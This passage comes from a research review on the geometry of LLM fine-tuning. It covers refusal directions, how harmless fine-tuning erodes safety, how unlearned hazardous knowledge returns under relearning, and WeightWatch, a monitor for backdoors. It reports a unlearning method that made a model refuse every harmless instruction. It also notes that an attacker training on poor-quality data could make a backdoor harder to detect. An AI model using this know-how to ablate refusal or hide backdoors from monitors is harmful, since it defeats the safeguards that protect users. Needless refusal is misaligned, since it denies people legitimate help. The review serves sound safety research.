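The steps on refusals moved activations along the refusal direction, while steps on compliant answers or random English words moved them the opposite way. At layer 7, the main axis of movement had an average cosine of 0.56 with the refusal direction across seven sets of prompts. This is weaker evidence about the direction's origin than it seems, because Labunets took the steps in the finished chat model. If a direction already controls refusal, training the model to refuse more should move activations along that direction, whatever its origin. After Labunets subtracted the average movement, the remaining subspace at layer 7 overlapped with the refusal subspace about as much for random words as for refusals.

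Labunets tested the account more directly by fine-tuning separate copies of the chat model on 40 harmless chemistry questions paired with refusals. Each copy's refusals used 1, 4, 8, 12 or 16 different opening tokens in balanced proportions. At the first checkpoint where each copy refused at least 60% of the questions, copies trained on more varied openings had refusal activations of higher stable rank, and removing their difference-of-means direction prevented fewer refusals. The largest drop in refusal rate from removing the direction at any point in training was 55 percentage points with 8 openings and 37.5 points with 16.

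Those figures correspond to 22 and 15 refusals on 40 questions, a difference of seven. The copies also trained for different numbers of steps before reaching 60%, and they all started from a chat model that already had a refusal direction. A copy learning one familiar opening could reuse that direction, while unusual openings might require something new. This would produce the same result without the proposed mechanism. Repeating the experiment from the base model would remove this possibility.

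The experiment also does not show that varied openings stop a determined attacker, and Labunets does not consider them a complete defence. Labunets removed only one direction, the attack that spreading refusal over several directions should weaken most, and left attacks on several directions for later work. The attack did have one advantage, because Labunets derived its direction from the same questions used to test it. The derivation covers only supervised fine-tuning and the first token of the reply, and all the tests use one English-language model with about a billion parameters.

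### Why later tokens may contribute less

Two other papers give reasons why the opening could dominate refusal training even though the loss covers the whole reply. In *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026) point out that the base model can already continue a refusal once it has begun. In the formula above, tokens that the model already expects have small gradients. Lyu, Cai and colleagues prove that if the model gives the next token a probability above 1 − ε, the gradient of its predicted probabilities with respect to the weights is smaller than C√(2ε), where C limits how fast the scores can change. With ε = 0.02, the bound is 0.2C.

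They checked the premise on 256 harmful requests with two base models, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. The probability of the next token in a refusal rose sharply after the first few tokens, but levelled off at around 0.5. At that value the bound is C, which holds for any prediction, so the theorem is not useful for these models. The looser argument still holds, because a token with a probability of 0.5 has a smaller gradient than one with a very low probability.

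Young (2026), in *Why Is RLHF Alignment Shallow?*, offers an explanation based on the training objective instead. When training penalises harm, the gradient at each position equals a covariance between the expected harm of the reply and the score function, which describes how the weights affect the probability of the token there. If every likely continuation of "I can't help with that" is equally harmless, the next token doesn't change the expected harm, so the gradient there is zero. Young proposes adding penalties for failing to recover from a bad start, so that later positions have a gradient too.

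Training on refusals whose later wording is hard to predict would distinguish the two accounts. Lyu and colleagues' reasoning implies that the later tokens would then have large gradients in supervised training, while Young's implies that they would still have none under an objective that scores only harm. Both accounts could be right about the kind of training they describe.

### How harmless fine-tuning could erode safety

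Springer and colleagues ask why fine-tuning on harmless data weakens refusal. If safety depends on d directions in a space of n weights, a random update has on average d/n of its squared length in those directions. For 1,000 directions among a billion weights, that is one millionth. Real fine-tuning does far more damage than a random update would, and Springer and colleagues attribute the difference to the curvature of the loss.

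They measure safety by the log-probability that the model gives to ideal responses. For a small change Δθ in the weights, the loss of safety is about

½ ΔθᵀFΔθ

where F, the Fisher information matrix, describes how strongly the model's predictions on safety prompts respond to each direction in weight space. The formula has no first-order term because they assume that the aligned model is already perfect on those prompts. An appendix relaxes this and assumes only that the formula is a lower bound, up to a cubic error.

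The theory then has three conditions. Nearly all of F must lie in a few sensitive directions. The gradient g of the new task must start out almost orthogonal to them. And g must turn towards them as the weights move, which requires the vector (∇g)g, the rate at which g changes along its own direction, to have a component there. If training takes infinitely small steps for a time t, the weights move by

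−tg + (t²/2)(∇g)g + smaller terms

The first term has almost no component along the sensitive directions, but the second term does have one, so movement along them grows as t². Since damage grows with the square of that movement, it should grow as t⁴.

A model with two weights, x and y, is enough to show this. Suppose that safety depends on y but not on x, and that the new task's loss is −x − cxy. If training starts at x = y = 0, the gradient at first has no y component. But as x grows, raising y also lowers the loss, so after a short training time t, x ≈ t and y ≈ ct²/2. If the loss of safety is ½λy², it is then about λc²t⁴/8, so doubling the training time multiplies it by about 16.

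The damage that Springer and colleagues call inevitable follows only if the third condition holds. Their proof of the t⁴ law also has a gap, because its lower bound subtracts an error of order t³, which is larger than t⁴ in the early period that the law describes. At t = 0.1, for example, t³ is 0.001 and t⁴ is 0.0001. Springer and colleagues also argue that null-space defences protect only temporarily, because the training path bends back towards the sensitive directions. GuardSpace, which kept harmful answers rare, avoids much of this problem by restricting the update at every step.

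To test the first condition, the team estimated F from 100 safe answers, after compressing each weight matrix to 4,096 numbers by random projection. The eigenvalues fell steeply. But if each answer contributes one gradient, the estimate can have at most 100 non-zero eigenvalues, so some of the steepness comes from the sample size. An estimate from 100 answers to ordinary questions would show whether the rest is related to safety.

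They then fine-tuned two small models on seven datasets. The table gives the average harmfulness of the answers to 520 dangerous requests, rated from 1 to 5 by another model.

| Training data (from Springer and colleagues) | Qwen3-1.7B: full | Qwen3-1.7B: LoRA | Llama-3.2-3B: full | Llama-3.2-3B: LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.24 | 1.24 | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| Dialogue summaries | 2.15 | 2.07 | 1.77 | 1.10 |
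| Random instructions | 2.92 | 2.68 | 1.76 | 1.31 |
| School maths | 3.42 | 3.63 | 1.38 | 1.10 |
| Instructions selected to weaken safety | 3.68 | 3.15 | 3.70 | 1.18 |
| Risky financial advice | 3.78 | 3.94 | 3.82 | 4.71 |
| Bad medical advice | 3.86 | 3.92 | 3.65 | 2.46 |
| Harmful answers | 3.98 | 4.55 | 4.51 | 4.89 |

Harmless data damaged Qwen severely but did almost no damage to Llama with LoRA. The team computed an overlap score for each update, ΔθᵀFΔθ in the compressed space, to explain such differences. With full fine-tuning, bad advice and harmful answers scored higher than the harmless datasets. The selected instructions' scores did not stand out, although these instructions were about as damaging as the medical advice. With LoRA, the score did not track harmfulness.

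The maths result for Qwen is also hard to explain with the theory. The score uses the whole update, so it includes any drift caused by curvature, yet the maths data raised harmfulness to 3.42 despite scoring low. The score also grows with the square of the update's size, so a dataset that moves the weights further can score higher without pointing any more towards safety. Rescaling all the updates to the same size would remove that effect.

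None of this tests the curvature itself. Springer and colleagues did not track the damage over time or measure (∇g)g, which they consider too computationally demanding. A rough estimate should be feasible, however, because the change in the gradient after one small step, divided by the step size, approximates that vector up to its sign. There is also a simpler explanation that does not need curvature. Ponkshe and colleagues found that the main directions of alignment updates also help with learning maths, so harmless training may move along sensitive directions from the start.

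### Refusal directions under different training methods

If the wording of refusals shapes the refusal direction, changing the wording should affect that direction more than changing the loss does. Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) made a relevant comparison in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*. They trained the base versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-8B in three ways: supervised fine-tuning, supervised fine-tuning on answers that first reason about whether the request is safe, and ORPO, which learns from pairs of better and worse answers. They then computed a difference-of-means refusal direction for each model from 256 pairs of harmful and harmless prompts.

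In all three model families, the directions from ordinary fine-tuning and ORPO were more similar to each other than either was to the direction from fine-tuning with reasoning. In Gemma, the cosine between the ordinary fine-tuning and ORPO directions fell from 0.8 in the middle layers to 0.72 in the late ones. Recomputing the same model's direction with resampled prompts mostly gave cosines above 0.9, so the methods seem to produce different directions.

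Nguyen and colleagues conclude that the training objective, and not only the data, shapes refusal, but their results are at least as strong evidence for the role of the data. The two kinds of supervised fine-tuning used the same loss and the same 20,000 prompts and differed only in the text of the answers, yet their directions were less alike than those of ordinary fine-tuning and ORPO, which used different losses and different prompts (ORPO had its own set of 11,179).

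The reasoning may also change what the refusal direction measures. The Gemma and Qwen models trained with reasoning begin their replies to both harmful and harmless requests with a reasoning block. If Nguyen and colleagues recorded activations at the end of the prompt, as Arditi and colleagues did, these models were not yet choosing between refusal and compliance. The first-token account would then predict a weak refusal direction at that point. Consistent with this, the direction in Qwen grew only gradually through the layers after training with reasoning, whereas with the other two methods it peaked in layers 22 to 30 of 36. Measuring the direction at the end of the reasoning would show whether it appears there in its usual form.

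Despite these differences, steering has inconsistent effects. Adding the direction to Gemma trained with reasoning reduced the jailbreak success rate from 36.0% to 17.2%, but it had little effect in Qwen trained the same way (32.4% and 30.8%).

Labunets compared successive training stages of OLMo 2 1B. Removing the base model's harmful-minus-harmless direction had almost no effect, partly because that model rarely refused. A working refusal direction was present after supervised fine-tuning and stayed nearly the same through DPO and reinforcement learning, although removing it prevented more refusals after the later stages. Each stage started from the one before, so the comparison shows that later training can keep an existing direction, but not that each method would produce the same direction on its own.

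### Data, optimiser or pretrained model?

The accounts attribute concentration to the training data, the optimisation, or the pretrained model, and most existing results are consistent with more than one of these causes. Labunets's explanation, based on varied openings, concerns the data. Springer and colleagues' explanation, based on curvature, concerns the path that gradient descent takes. Lyu and colleagues' explanation depends on what the base model can already do, as does any explanation based on the persona subspace that Nadaf found before harmful fine-tuning.

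A simple experiment could test whether the refusal direction comes from the fine-tuning data or from pretraining. Researchers could fine-tune two copies of a base model on the same requests, with refusals that always begin with "I" for one copy and "Unfortunately" for the other. The stable rank of the targets is 1 in both cases. If the openings create the refusal direction, the two copies should have different directions, at least in the late layers, where the gradient depends most directly on the token's output vector. If fine-tuning mainly connects harmful requests to a mechanism that the base model already has, the directions should be nearly the same. Du and colleagues' finding that a post-trained refusal direction also works in the base model favours the second outcome, but their post-trained models may all have learned similar openings.

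If the concentration of updates is an effect of optimisation, it should change with the optimiser or the step size when the data and base model stay fixed. If harmless training overlaps with the sensitive directions from the start, movement along them should grow in proportion to training time t, and damage in proportion to t². If curvature bends the path towards them, movement should grow as t² and damage as t⁴. Saving the weights every few steps early in fine-tuning and plotting movement and damage against t on logarithmic axes would show which prediction fits better.

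Data and pretraining probably don't fully explain emergent misalignment, since switching from LoRA to full fine-tuning was enough to reverse the shift along Drake and Eberstadt's persona direction on one set of test prompts.

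## Retraining experiments on unlearning and refusal

If fine-tuning changes a model mainly along a few directions, a little more training along the same directions might undo the change. Researchers have tested this most thoroughly on unlearning, by measuring how much lost knowledge the model recovers after retraining. Similar tests on refusal show that a behaviour can return even when the edit that removed it is still in the weights.

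### Why forgotten knowledge comes back

An attacker who retrains a model on facts it has unlearned may be teaching them again rather than recovering them. To rule this out, Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, use a test design from Deeb and Roger. They make a model unlearn a set of facts, retrain it on 80% of them, and test it on the other 20%, which have as little as possible in common with the rest. If accuracy on that 20% rises, the model probably still contained those facts after unlearning.

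To see where the knowledge returns, they ran Llama-3.1-8B on the material to be forgotten and found the principal components of its MLP activations. They then followed the activations along each component v. If h₀ is the original activation, h₁ the activation after unlearning and h₂ the activation after relearning, then

recovery = (h₁ − h₂)·v / (h₁ − h₀)·v

Recovery is the share of the change from unlearning that relearning reverses. If unlearning moves an activation from 10 to 2 along a component and relearning brings it back to 9, the recovery is 7/8, or 88%. Unlearning changed the activations mostly along the dominant components, those with the most variance. Relearning often reversed more than 90% of the change along these components, but a much smaller share along the minor ones.

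Xiao and colleagues explain this by treating training as approximately linear. After T steps of relearning, the recovery along a component with variance σ² is then about

1 − exp(−cσ²T)

where c is a constant. If a dominant component has 100 times the variance of a minor one, the minor one has recovered only 3% by the time the dominant one has recovered 95%.

Unlearning mostly changes the dominant components, as expected, because activations vary most along them by definition and almost any change to the network shows up there. Even shrinking every activation by a tenth would have this effect. Comparison with an ordinary fine-tune of the same size would show whether unlearning is unusual. The recovery measure is also unreliable for minor components, because it divides by a change that may be close to zero. Experiments that move the change away from the dominant components are better evidence.

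### Moving the change into minor components

In minor component unlearning (MCU), Xiao and colleagues subtract the mean direction and the strongest components from the activations before computing the unlearning loss, so that training mostly changes what is left. They also combined MCU with an earlier technique called CIR, which removes dominant components from the gradient instead. The table gives percentage accuracy on questions about hazardous knowledge. The original model scored 57.6% on cybersecurity and 64.0% on biology, and guessing would give about 25%.

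| Method (Llama-3.1-8B, from Xiao and colleagues) | Cybersecurity: unlearned | Cybersecurity: relearned | Biology: unlearned | Biology: relearned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic unlearning | 27.3 | 55.8 | 29.9 | 58.8 |
| With MCU | 26.0 | 52.0 | 29.1 | 57.5 |
| With CIR | 20.2 | 37.2 | 22.1 | 29.7 |
| With both | 25.9 | 31.6 | 22.8 | 26.4 |

MCU does little alone, and most of the protection comes from CIR. The narrower gap between unlearned and relearned scores, which Xiao and colleagues stress, overstates MCU's benefit. With CIR alone, the cybersecurity score starts at 20.2%, below chance, so part of its 17-point rise during relearning is only a return to chance. The relearned scores are a fairer comparison, and by that measure MCU adds 5.6 points of protection in cybersecurity and 3.3 in biology.

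The team tested whether the dominant components matter by removing the same number of middle components or random directions instead. Neither helped much, with relearned scores of 36.9% and 37.6% in cybersecurity and 29.3% and 29.7% in biology. The biology results are sensitive to small changes in the method. The relearned score was 35.4% when the team left the mean direction in and 36.7% when they removed only two directions, both worse than CIR without MCU. These changes in score are larger than the difference between MCU and its controls, so repeated runs are needed to confirm the advantage in biology.

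### A more selective weight update

*RepSelect* (Sondej, Yang and Mahdi, 2026) applies the same idea to the weight update. It computes the gradient of each MLP matrix on the material to be forgotten, decomposes it with SVD, and weakens its 512 strongest directions before making a single update. The method multiplies the strength of a direction with singular value σᵢ by σ₅₁₂/σᵢ twice, once for the update's inputs and once for its outputs. A direction that was 50 times stronger than the 512th therefore ends up 50 times weaker.

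In *Spectral Unlearning*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) change the balance less drastically, using updates that give every singular direction of the gradient approximately the same strength. They report that this also reduces recovery under relearning.

In one layer of Llama-3.1-8B, Sondej and colleagues measured each update's energy along components of the activations on the forgotten material. The 50 strongest activation components accounted for 34% of the energy in all the components analysed for relearning, 33% to 41% for standard unlearning methods, and only about 6% for RepSelect. Standard unlearning and relearning therefore change the weights along many of the same input directions.

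The strong components seem more distinctive of the forgotten material than the weak ones, although Sondej and colleagues describe the weak ones as specific to it. In their figures, the ten strongest components hold 19.3% of the variance on the forgotten material and 4.5% on ordinary biology text, a ratio of 4.3, while the ratio for components 300 to 400 is only 1.4. This difference is partly built in, because the team fitted the components to the forgotten material. The clearer advantage of the weak components is that they play little part in representing ordinary text, so changing them does less damage. The version of RepSelect that the team now recommends is consistent with this, since it uses ordinary text to choose which directions to weaken.

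Before unlearning, Llama-3.1-8B gave the correct answers to held-out biology questions an average per-token probability of 16.0%. After unlearning and relearning, the probability was 3.8% with RepSelect and 14.8% with negative preference optimisation (NPO), a standard method that trains the model to treat the text to be forgotten as a dispreferred answer.

But most of this difference existed before relearning, when the probability was 2.0% with RepSelect and 13.7% with NPO. Relearning added 1.8 points with RepSelect, 1.1 with NPO, and 0.8 for a model that had never unlearned anything. The comparison mainly shows how little NPO removed before reaching the team's limit on changes to the model's predictions for Wikipedia text. Even when the limit was raised thirtyfold, all the standard methods left the probability above 11% after relearning.

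A test without retraining gives clearer evidence that NPO hides knowledge. NPO reduced the model's score on the biology questions from 49.5% to 13.9%, but putting five related examples in the prompt raised it to 51.1%. The original model scored 51.7% with the same examples. RepSelect's score stayed at 0.1%.

RepSelect was much less effective at removing a tendency. Sondej and colleagues used it to make Llama-3.1-8B less willing to give advice on abusing animals. The probability of the harmful answers fell from 15.6% to 12.8%, then rose to 17.8% after retraining, higher than before unlearning. That was still 13% lower than in an untouched model given the same retraining, whereas the standard methods lost their whole effect. The team points out that a 13% reduction per token compounds to 99.9% over a 50-token answer, but this applies to one exact wording, and a model can give harmful advice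 in many others.

### Unlearning towards a refusal vector

Unlearning can also change whether a model refuses requests unrelated to the forgotten material. In *Beyond forgetting*, Dang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) study methods that push a model's activations on the material to be forgotten along a fixed vector while holding its activations on other text in place. Earlier methods usually used a random vector. Dang and colleagues instead used the direction that best separates harmful from harmless instructions to make models unlearn hazardous knowledge of biology and cybersecurity.

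Both vectors lowered Llama-3-8B's score on the hazardous questions by similar amounts, from 58.7% to 34.0% with the random vector and 31.8% with the refusal vector. But its refusal rate on harmless instructions rose from 3.8% to 100% with the refusal vector, compared with 4.8% with the random one. Zephyr-7B's rate rose from 8.6% to 37.5% with the refusal vector and to 9.6% with the random one. Training the models instead to lose the refusal component on the forgotten material reduced refusal of harmful requests from 98.1% to 1.9% in Llama and from 90.3% to 49.0% in Zephyr.

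These experiments show that a change trained on one kind of text can affect a model's behavior on other text when the change is along a direction the model uses everywhere. The choice of text to preserve may have made this worse. Dang and colleagues held activations in place only on Wikipedia text, which contains no instructions, so nothing in the training stopped the model from treating every instruction as harmful. Adding ordinary instructions to the preserved text would test whether this choice contributed. The problem was also barely visible on MMLU, the usual check for side effects, where the Llama model that refused every harmless instruction lost only 1.3 points.

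### Removing refusal in one domain

In *From Narrow Unlearning to Emergent Misalignment*, Mushtaq, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2025) used unlearning to remove refusals in one domain and measured refusal in six others. The table gives Mistral-7B's refusal rates, in percent, for four of the seven domains. "Safety" here means one category of harmful requests.

| Refusals removed (Mistral-7B, from Mushtaq and colleagues) | Cybersecurity | Safety | Bias | Medical and legal |
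|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.0 | 94.0 | 96.5 | 45.8 |
| Cybersecurity | 6.0 | 64.0 | 94.5 | 39.6 |
| Safety | 10.0 | 36.6 | 39.5 | 16.7 |
| Safety, with refusals from other domains in the training data | 69.5 | 40.9 | 56.5 | 26.0 |

Removing safety refusals greatly reduced refusal in the other three domains, whereas removing cybersecurity refusals mainly affected safety. Qwen2.5-7B had a similar imbalance. Removing its cybersecurity refusals cut the refusal rate in that domain from 93% to 10%, but the rates for safety and bias stayed above 90%. If a single direction controlled all refusals equally, one domain's refusals should not be removable so selectively.

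Training on refusal examples from the affected domains restored Mistral's cybersecurity refusals but only partly restored its refusals in the other domains. Ordinary fine-tuning on compliant answers caused a similar spread, so unlearning itself is probably not the cause.

Mushtaq and colleagues looked for an explanation in the activations of the original models. At layer 5, the main direction for safety prompts was similar to the activations from all the other domains, while the main direction for cybersecurity prompts was similar mainly to the safety activations. This matches the pattern of spread, but two interventions are only weak evidence that overlap predicts damage. The safety prompts come from several general collections of harmful requests, so they may be more varied than the cybersecurity prompts, in which case the effects of training on them would spread further regardless of the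 overlap. The team calls the effect emergent misalignment, but they measured only refusal, and a change in refusal is much narrower than the change Betley and colleagues found.

### Unlearning a persona

A persona is harder to define as a target for unlearning because it can appear in answers with quite different content. In *LLM Persona Unlearning*, Li, Shi and colleagues (2026) used NPO to train Llama-3.1-8B to forget an impolite persona. The passages that could be recovered from its original impolite answers became about 80% shorter, but the model was still rude in other words. Its forgetting score rose only from 5.3 to 8.5, on a scale where 100 means that the persona never appears. A measure based on content can therefore exaggerate forgetting, and the low probabilities of particular harmful answers in the RepSelect experiments may do the same.

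The paper's own method, PACE, starts from pairs of answers to the same questions, one in the target persona and the other in a desirable counterpart. The difference between the two means gives a persona direction. Training then changes the model's state just before it answers. One part of the loss pushes the state's component along the persona direction below the counterpart's level, and the other aligns the rest of the state with the counterpart's.

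Both parts are necessary. In a test on a sycophantic persona in Gemma-4-12B, the forgetting score was 18.3 with the first part alone, 14.9 with the second alone and 59.2 with both. Pushing the model along a single direction was therefore not enough to remove the persona, even though that direction came from a contrast designed to isolate it.

In Llama-3.1-8B, PACE achieved forgetting scores of 90 or more for all five personas when ordinary prompts requested them. When another model made five successive attempts to bring out each persona, and only the most successful attempt counted, the score fell from 99.5 to 75.5 for sycophancy and from 90.5 to 70.5 for hallucination (inventing facts). It stayed above 90 for the impolite, apathetic and evil personas. Taking the worst of five answers would lower the score somewhat even if the prompts were no stronger, so repeating an ordinary prompt five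 times would be a useful comparison. The tests also didn't change the model's weights, so they don't show whether the personas would stay suppressed after further training.

The results fit a distinction between habits the model already has and roles it plays on request. Models flatter users and invent facts without being asked, so removing the instruction's effect may leave these habits in place. They are rarely rude or malicious unless instructed to be. Testing the edited models without a persona instruction would show whether this difference explains the results.

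### Refusal that returns while the edit stays

In *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026) studied how long a steering edit lasts once it is part of the weights. They computed a refusal direction for each of five chat models and removed it, fully or partly, from the matrices that write to the residual stream. They then trained every weight in two ways: supervised fine-tuning on a general instruction dataset in which about 0.1% of the answers are refusals, and reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) with a reward model that gives harmful answers low scores. The table shows how many of 100 harmful requests each model refused.

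| Model (from Glass and colleagues) | Original | Edited | Edited, then supervised fine-tuning | Edited, then RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 97 | 8 | 63 | 8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96 | 1 | 51 | 1 |
| Llama-3-8B | 98 | 4 | 45 | 3 |
| Qwen3-14B | 99 | 12 | 86 | 14 |
| SOLAR-10.7B | 60 | 4 | 62 | 10 |

Supervised fine-tuning restored much of the refusal in every model, while RLHF restored almost none. The two runs used different data and settings, so the table is not a fair comparison of the training methods. But the methods could plausibly differ, because supervised fine-tuning trains a model on written refusals, while RLHF trains it on its own answers. A model that hardly ever refuses gives RLHF few refusals to reinforce.

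A second edit, which shortened answers, lasted better under supervised fine-tuning. The three Llama models kept all of its effect, while SOLAR lost it completely. On average, the edit cut answers from 108 tokens to 61, and supervised fine-tuning lengthened them only to 69. Glass and colleagues attribute the difference between the two edits to the fine-tuning data, which contain explicit refusals but little that specifically encourages long answers. They did not test this directly by varying the number of refusals in the data.

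Retraining restored refusal but barely reversed the edit. If d is the refusal direction and W an edited matrix, the length of the vector dᵀW measures how strongly the matrix can write along d. On average, supervised fine-tuning restored 1% of the length that the refusal edit had removed, and the average over all the experiments was 0.4%. The models whose behaviour recovered most did not recover significantly more of this length.

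Glass and colleagues conclude that the models work around the edit. They may be right, but a small recovery in the length of dᵀW does not rule out a return to the same direction. This vector has thousands of entries, and refusal depends only on its dot product with the inputs that harmful prompts produce. If the original vector had a cosine of 0.01 with those inputs, a new vector with 1% of its length, fully aligned with them, would write just as much along d. In a similar case, Nadaf found that a persona subspace re-formed almost entirely inside the space that a weight edit had cleared. Glass and colleagues expect that d no longer controls refusal in the fine-tuned models, but they did not test this. They could do so by removing d again and checking whether refusal disappears.

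Either way, an inspection of the weights would be misleading, because the edit is still there after its effect has largely gone.

### Replay and the original refusal direction

To preserve refusal through later training, a developer can mix safety examples into the new data, a method called replay. In *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026) distinguished two ways of using these examples. They trained Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B with LoRA on three tasks in succession: writing code, summarising German news and answering science questions. Without replay, both models complied with more harmful requests at the end than at the start, regardless of task order.

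The replay experiments added 500 examples to the 5,000 for each task. Of the added examples, 350 were harmful requests with refusals and 150 were harmless requests with helpful answers. With supervised replay, the model learns to produce the supplied answers. With distillation, it learns to match the original model's scores for every possible next token at each point in those answers.

Supervised replay had by far the larger effect on Mistral. On average, it lowered the rate of harmful compliance to 51.1 percentage points below the original model's, but raised refusal of harmless requests that merely look dangerous by 53.4 points. Distillation lowered harmful compliance by 5.4 points and raised these mistaken refusals by 5.1. The reduction in harmful compliance relative to the increase in mistaken refusals was about the same for both methods, and distillation mostly left the model's behavior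 unchanged. Using both together reduced the mistaken refusals caused by supervised replay but also weakened some of its protection in Mistral. Scores on the three tasks changed little, so a developer who checked only those would have missed the difference.

Ruellan and Benavides-Prado also tracked how the refusal direction changed during training. In Mistral, distillation kept the direction closer to the original than supervised replay did, but the model trained with supervised replay complied with fewer harmful requests, so similarity to the original direction is a poor guide to compliance. In Llama, refusal after supervised replay mostly persisted even when they removed the refusal direction newly extracted from the retrained model.

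The Llama result does not show that refusal became high-dimensional. The team extracted the direction at one fixed layer and token position, and training may have moved the decision to refuse to another layer or position. Or the supplied refusals may have spread refusal over several directions, as Labunets found when refusals opened in varied ways. Removing the top few directions at several layers would help distinguish these possibilities.

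Some defences are nevertheless designed to preserve a model's geometry directly. ProCon penalises changes in activations along the refusal direction during fine-tuning, and SafeLoRA projects LoRA updates onto a subspace derived from the difference between aligned and unaligned weights. Ponkshe and colleagues found no subspace of this kind that was specific to safety, which is evidence against SafeLoRA's approach. GuardSpace, which keeps a layer's outputs on harmful prompts almost unchanged, is the most successful of these defences so far.

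Even if such a method works well, it can only be expected to keep a model about as safe as it was. Supervised replay lowered Mistral's rate of compliance with harmful requests by over 51 points, so the original model must have complied with more than half of them. Preserving its geometry would preserve that behaviour too. These methods therefore suit models that already refuse reliably, while others need new safety training, which may well rotate their refusal direction.

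### When low dimension makes reversal easy

A low-dimensional edit can still be hard to reverse by accident. Glass and colleagues removed at most one direction from each matrix, yet refusal stayed low throughout RLHF. Supervised training on data with a few refusals then restored much of the refusal behavior in the same edited models. The edit had the same dimension in both cases, so the training signal must account for the difference.

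Low dimension matters more when the edit only blocks access to something the model still contains. The NPO model had evidently kept its knowledge of biology, since five examples in the prompt were enough to bring it out. Because the knowledge is still there, relearning only has to move activations back along the dominant components, and nearly any text on the subject will do that. RepSelect avoids those components, so related text provides much less of the signal needed for relearning.

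An attacker who knows this could train along the weak directions instead. Sondej and colleagues tested two such attacks, and both recovered less than ordinary relearning did. A possible reason, from Xiao and colleagues, is that gradients from different examples tend to cancel along minor components, so an attacker who lacks the forgotten facts cannot tell which way to move. Their formula alone implies that every component recovers eventually, but if the gradients cancel, longer training would not help much either. Consistent with this, at the learning rate Sondej and colleagues chose, relearning levelled off within the ten passes through the data.

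This protection depends on the attacker not having the missing information, which is realistic for facts but not for tendencies. Other facts about viruses do not reveal a particular held-out fact, but a few harmful answers or refusals show a model how to produce more of them. Retraining can then teach the behaviour again, however many dimensions the original edit had. That would explain why RepSelect protected biology much better than it suppressed advice on animal abuse, and why 30 harmful examples could restore harmful answers in Orgad and colleagues' pruned models.

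To distinguish recovery from new learning, researchers need to compare the edited model with one that never had the behaviour, as Fu and Gao did for backdoors. For refusal, researchers could take a base model with no refusal training, teach it to follow instructions using data without refusals, and then give it the same supervised fine-tuning as Glass and colleagues' edited models. If it learned to refuse as quickly as the edited models did, the return of refusal in those models would not be evidence that any of the original mechanism had survived.

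## Auditing tests of what fine-tuning added

Most of the experiments so far began with a known behaviour, or at least with prompts that elicit it. An auditor who downloads a fine-tuned model may have neither. The original model's weights are often public, so the auditor can compute ΔW exactly. But the training data are usually private, and a backdoor's trigger could be any string or topic. Even Mahmoud and colleagues had to train their SAE classifier on one known backdoor before they could use it to look for others.

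If fine-tuning acts mainly through a few directions, the auditor could start from those directions and work back to the behaviour. To do this, the auditor has to find out which inputs the directions respond to, or which words they promote. Altaf found that updates from training on Wikipedia and Python code were as concentrated as updates from training on instructions, so counting the strong directions is not enough.

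### Monitoring a model through its weight update

*Watch the Weights* (Zhong and Raghunathan, 2025) introduced WeightWatch, a monitor that needs only the base and fine-tuned weights and a stream of ordinary prompts. In each layer, it computes the weight difference ΔW for the two matrices that write to the residual stream, the attention output matrix and the last MLP matrix. It keeps the top 20 left singular vectors of each ΔW, which are the directions the update writes most strongly.

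As prompts arrive, WeightWatch computes the cosine between each token's activation and each direction, and records the lowest and highest values so far for each direction. If a cosine from a new prompt falls outside this range by more than 0.01, the monitor flags the prompt and widens the range to include the new value. For example, if the cosines for one direction have ranged from −0.12 to 0.31, and a token in a new prompt has a cosine of 0.45, the monitor flags the prompt and the range becomes −0.12 to 0.45.

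This should work because the update shifts the activation along each direction u in proportion to how strongly the input matches the paired direction v. Ordinary text barely matches v, but a trigger the model has learned to respond to matches it strongly, so it shifts the activation unusually far along u.

Zhong and Raghunathan tested the WeightWatch monitor on versions of Llama 2 7B with backdoors that make them comply with harmful requests. The nine setups combined different triggers with LoRA, full fine-tuning or poisoned reinforcement learning. After about 45,000 ordinary conversations, the monitor flagged 93% to 100% of triggered completions in eight setups, with false alarms below 1%. In the ninth, a LoRA model with three alternative triggers, it flagged 66.7%.

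Zhong and Raghunathan attribute the low figure to two of the triggers, "2024" and "OpenAI", which are common in ordinary conversations. But when they repeated the training with rarer triggers, the monitor still flagged only 69.7% of completions. The quality of the training data may matter more, and an attacker who trains on poor data could make a backdoor harder to detect. In an earlier version of their full fine-tuning experiments, poor data made the models incoherent, and the average detection rates for the three trigger types were 99%, 56% and 73%. With cleaner data, the rates rose to 100%, 100% and 93%.

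Monitoring each direction separately improved detection. In the five models trained with poisoned reinforcement learning, WeightWatch flagged 98.7% to 100% of triggered prompts before the model began to reply. A simpler monitor that measured only how far the fine-tuned model's activations had moved from the base model's flagged 11.5% to 97.4%. The simpler monitor also flagged 39% to 85% of harmful prompts without a trigger, because safety training had changed the activations on those prompts too.

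### How many false alarms to expect

Zhong and Raghunathan prove a limit on false alarms that does not depend on the model. Suppose that the monitor has seen n − 1 ordinary prompts and a similar one arrives. For any one direction, each of the n prompts is equally likely to have the highest cosine, so the chance that the new prompt sets a record is 1/n. The chance of a record low is also 1/n. Adding these chances over t directions gives

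false-alarm rate ≤ 2t/n

With 20 directions in each of two matrices and 32 layers, t is 20 × 2 × 32 = 1,280. The bound is 2,560/n, which falls to 1% only at 256,000 prompts. The actual monitor leaves out the last three layers but keeps separate ranges for the user's tokens and the model's, so it has 2,320 ranges and needs 464,000 prompts for the same bound.

After 45,000 prompts, the simpler calculation gives an upper bound of 5.7%, but the observed average rates in the nine backdoor setups were 0.2% to 0.7%. In a longer run on Llama 3.1 8B, the rate after n prompts stayed between about 200/n and 500/n, so it fell to 1% after 20,000 to 50,000 prompts. The bound is loose partly because it adds the chances for all directions as if no prompt could set two records at once. An unusual prompt probably sets several, since the residual stream carries much the same vector from one layer to the next.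 The 0.01 tolerance also prevents some flags.

The proof assumes that new prompts resemble the earlier ones, but a service may attract new kinds of users after calibration. When Zhong and Raghunathan tried 1,000 prompts from a different collection of conversations, the false-alarm rate reached 1.3% for one model, which suggests that a moderate change in traffic does little harm. Even at a rate of 0.5%, though, a service with a million prompts a day would start with about 5,000 false alarms a day.

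### What a flag means

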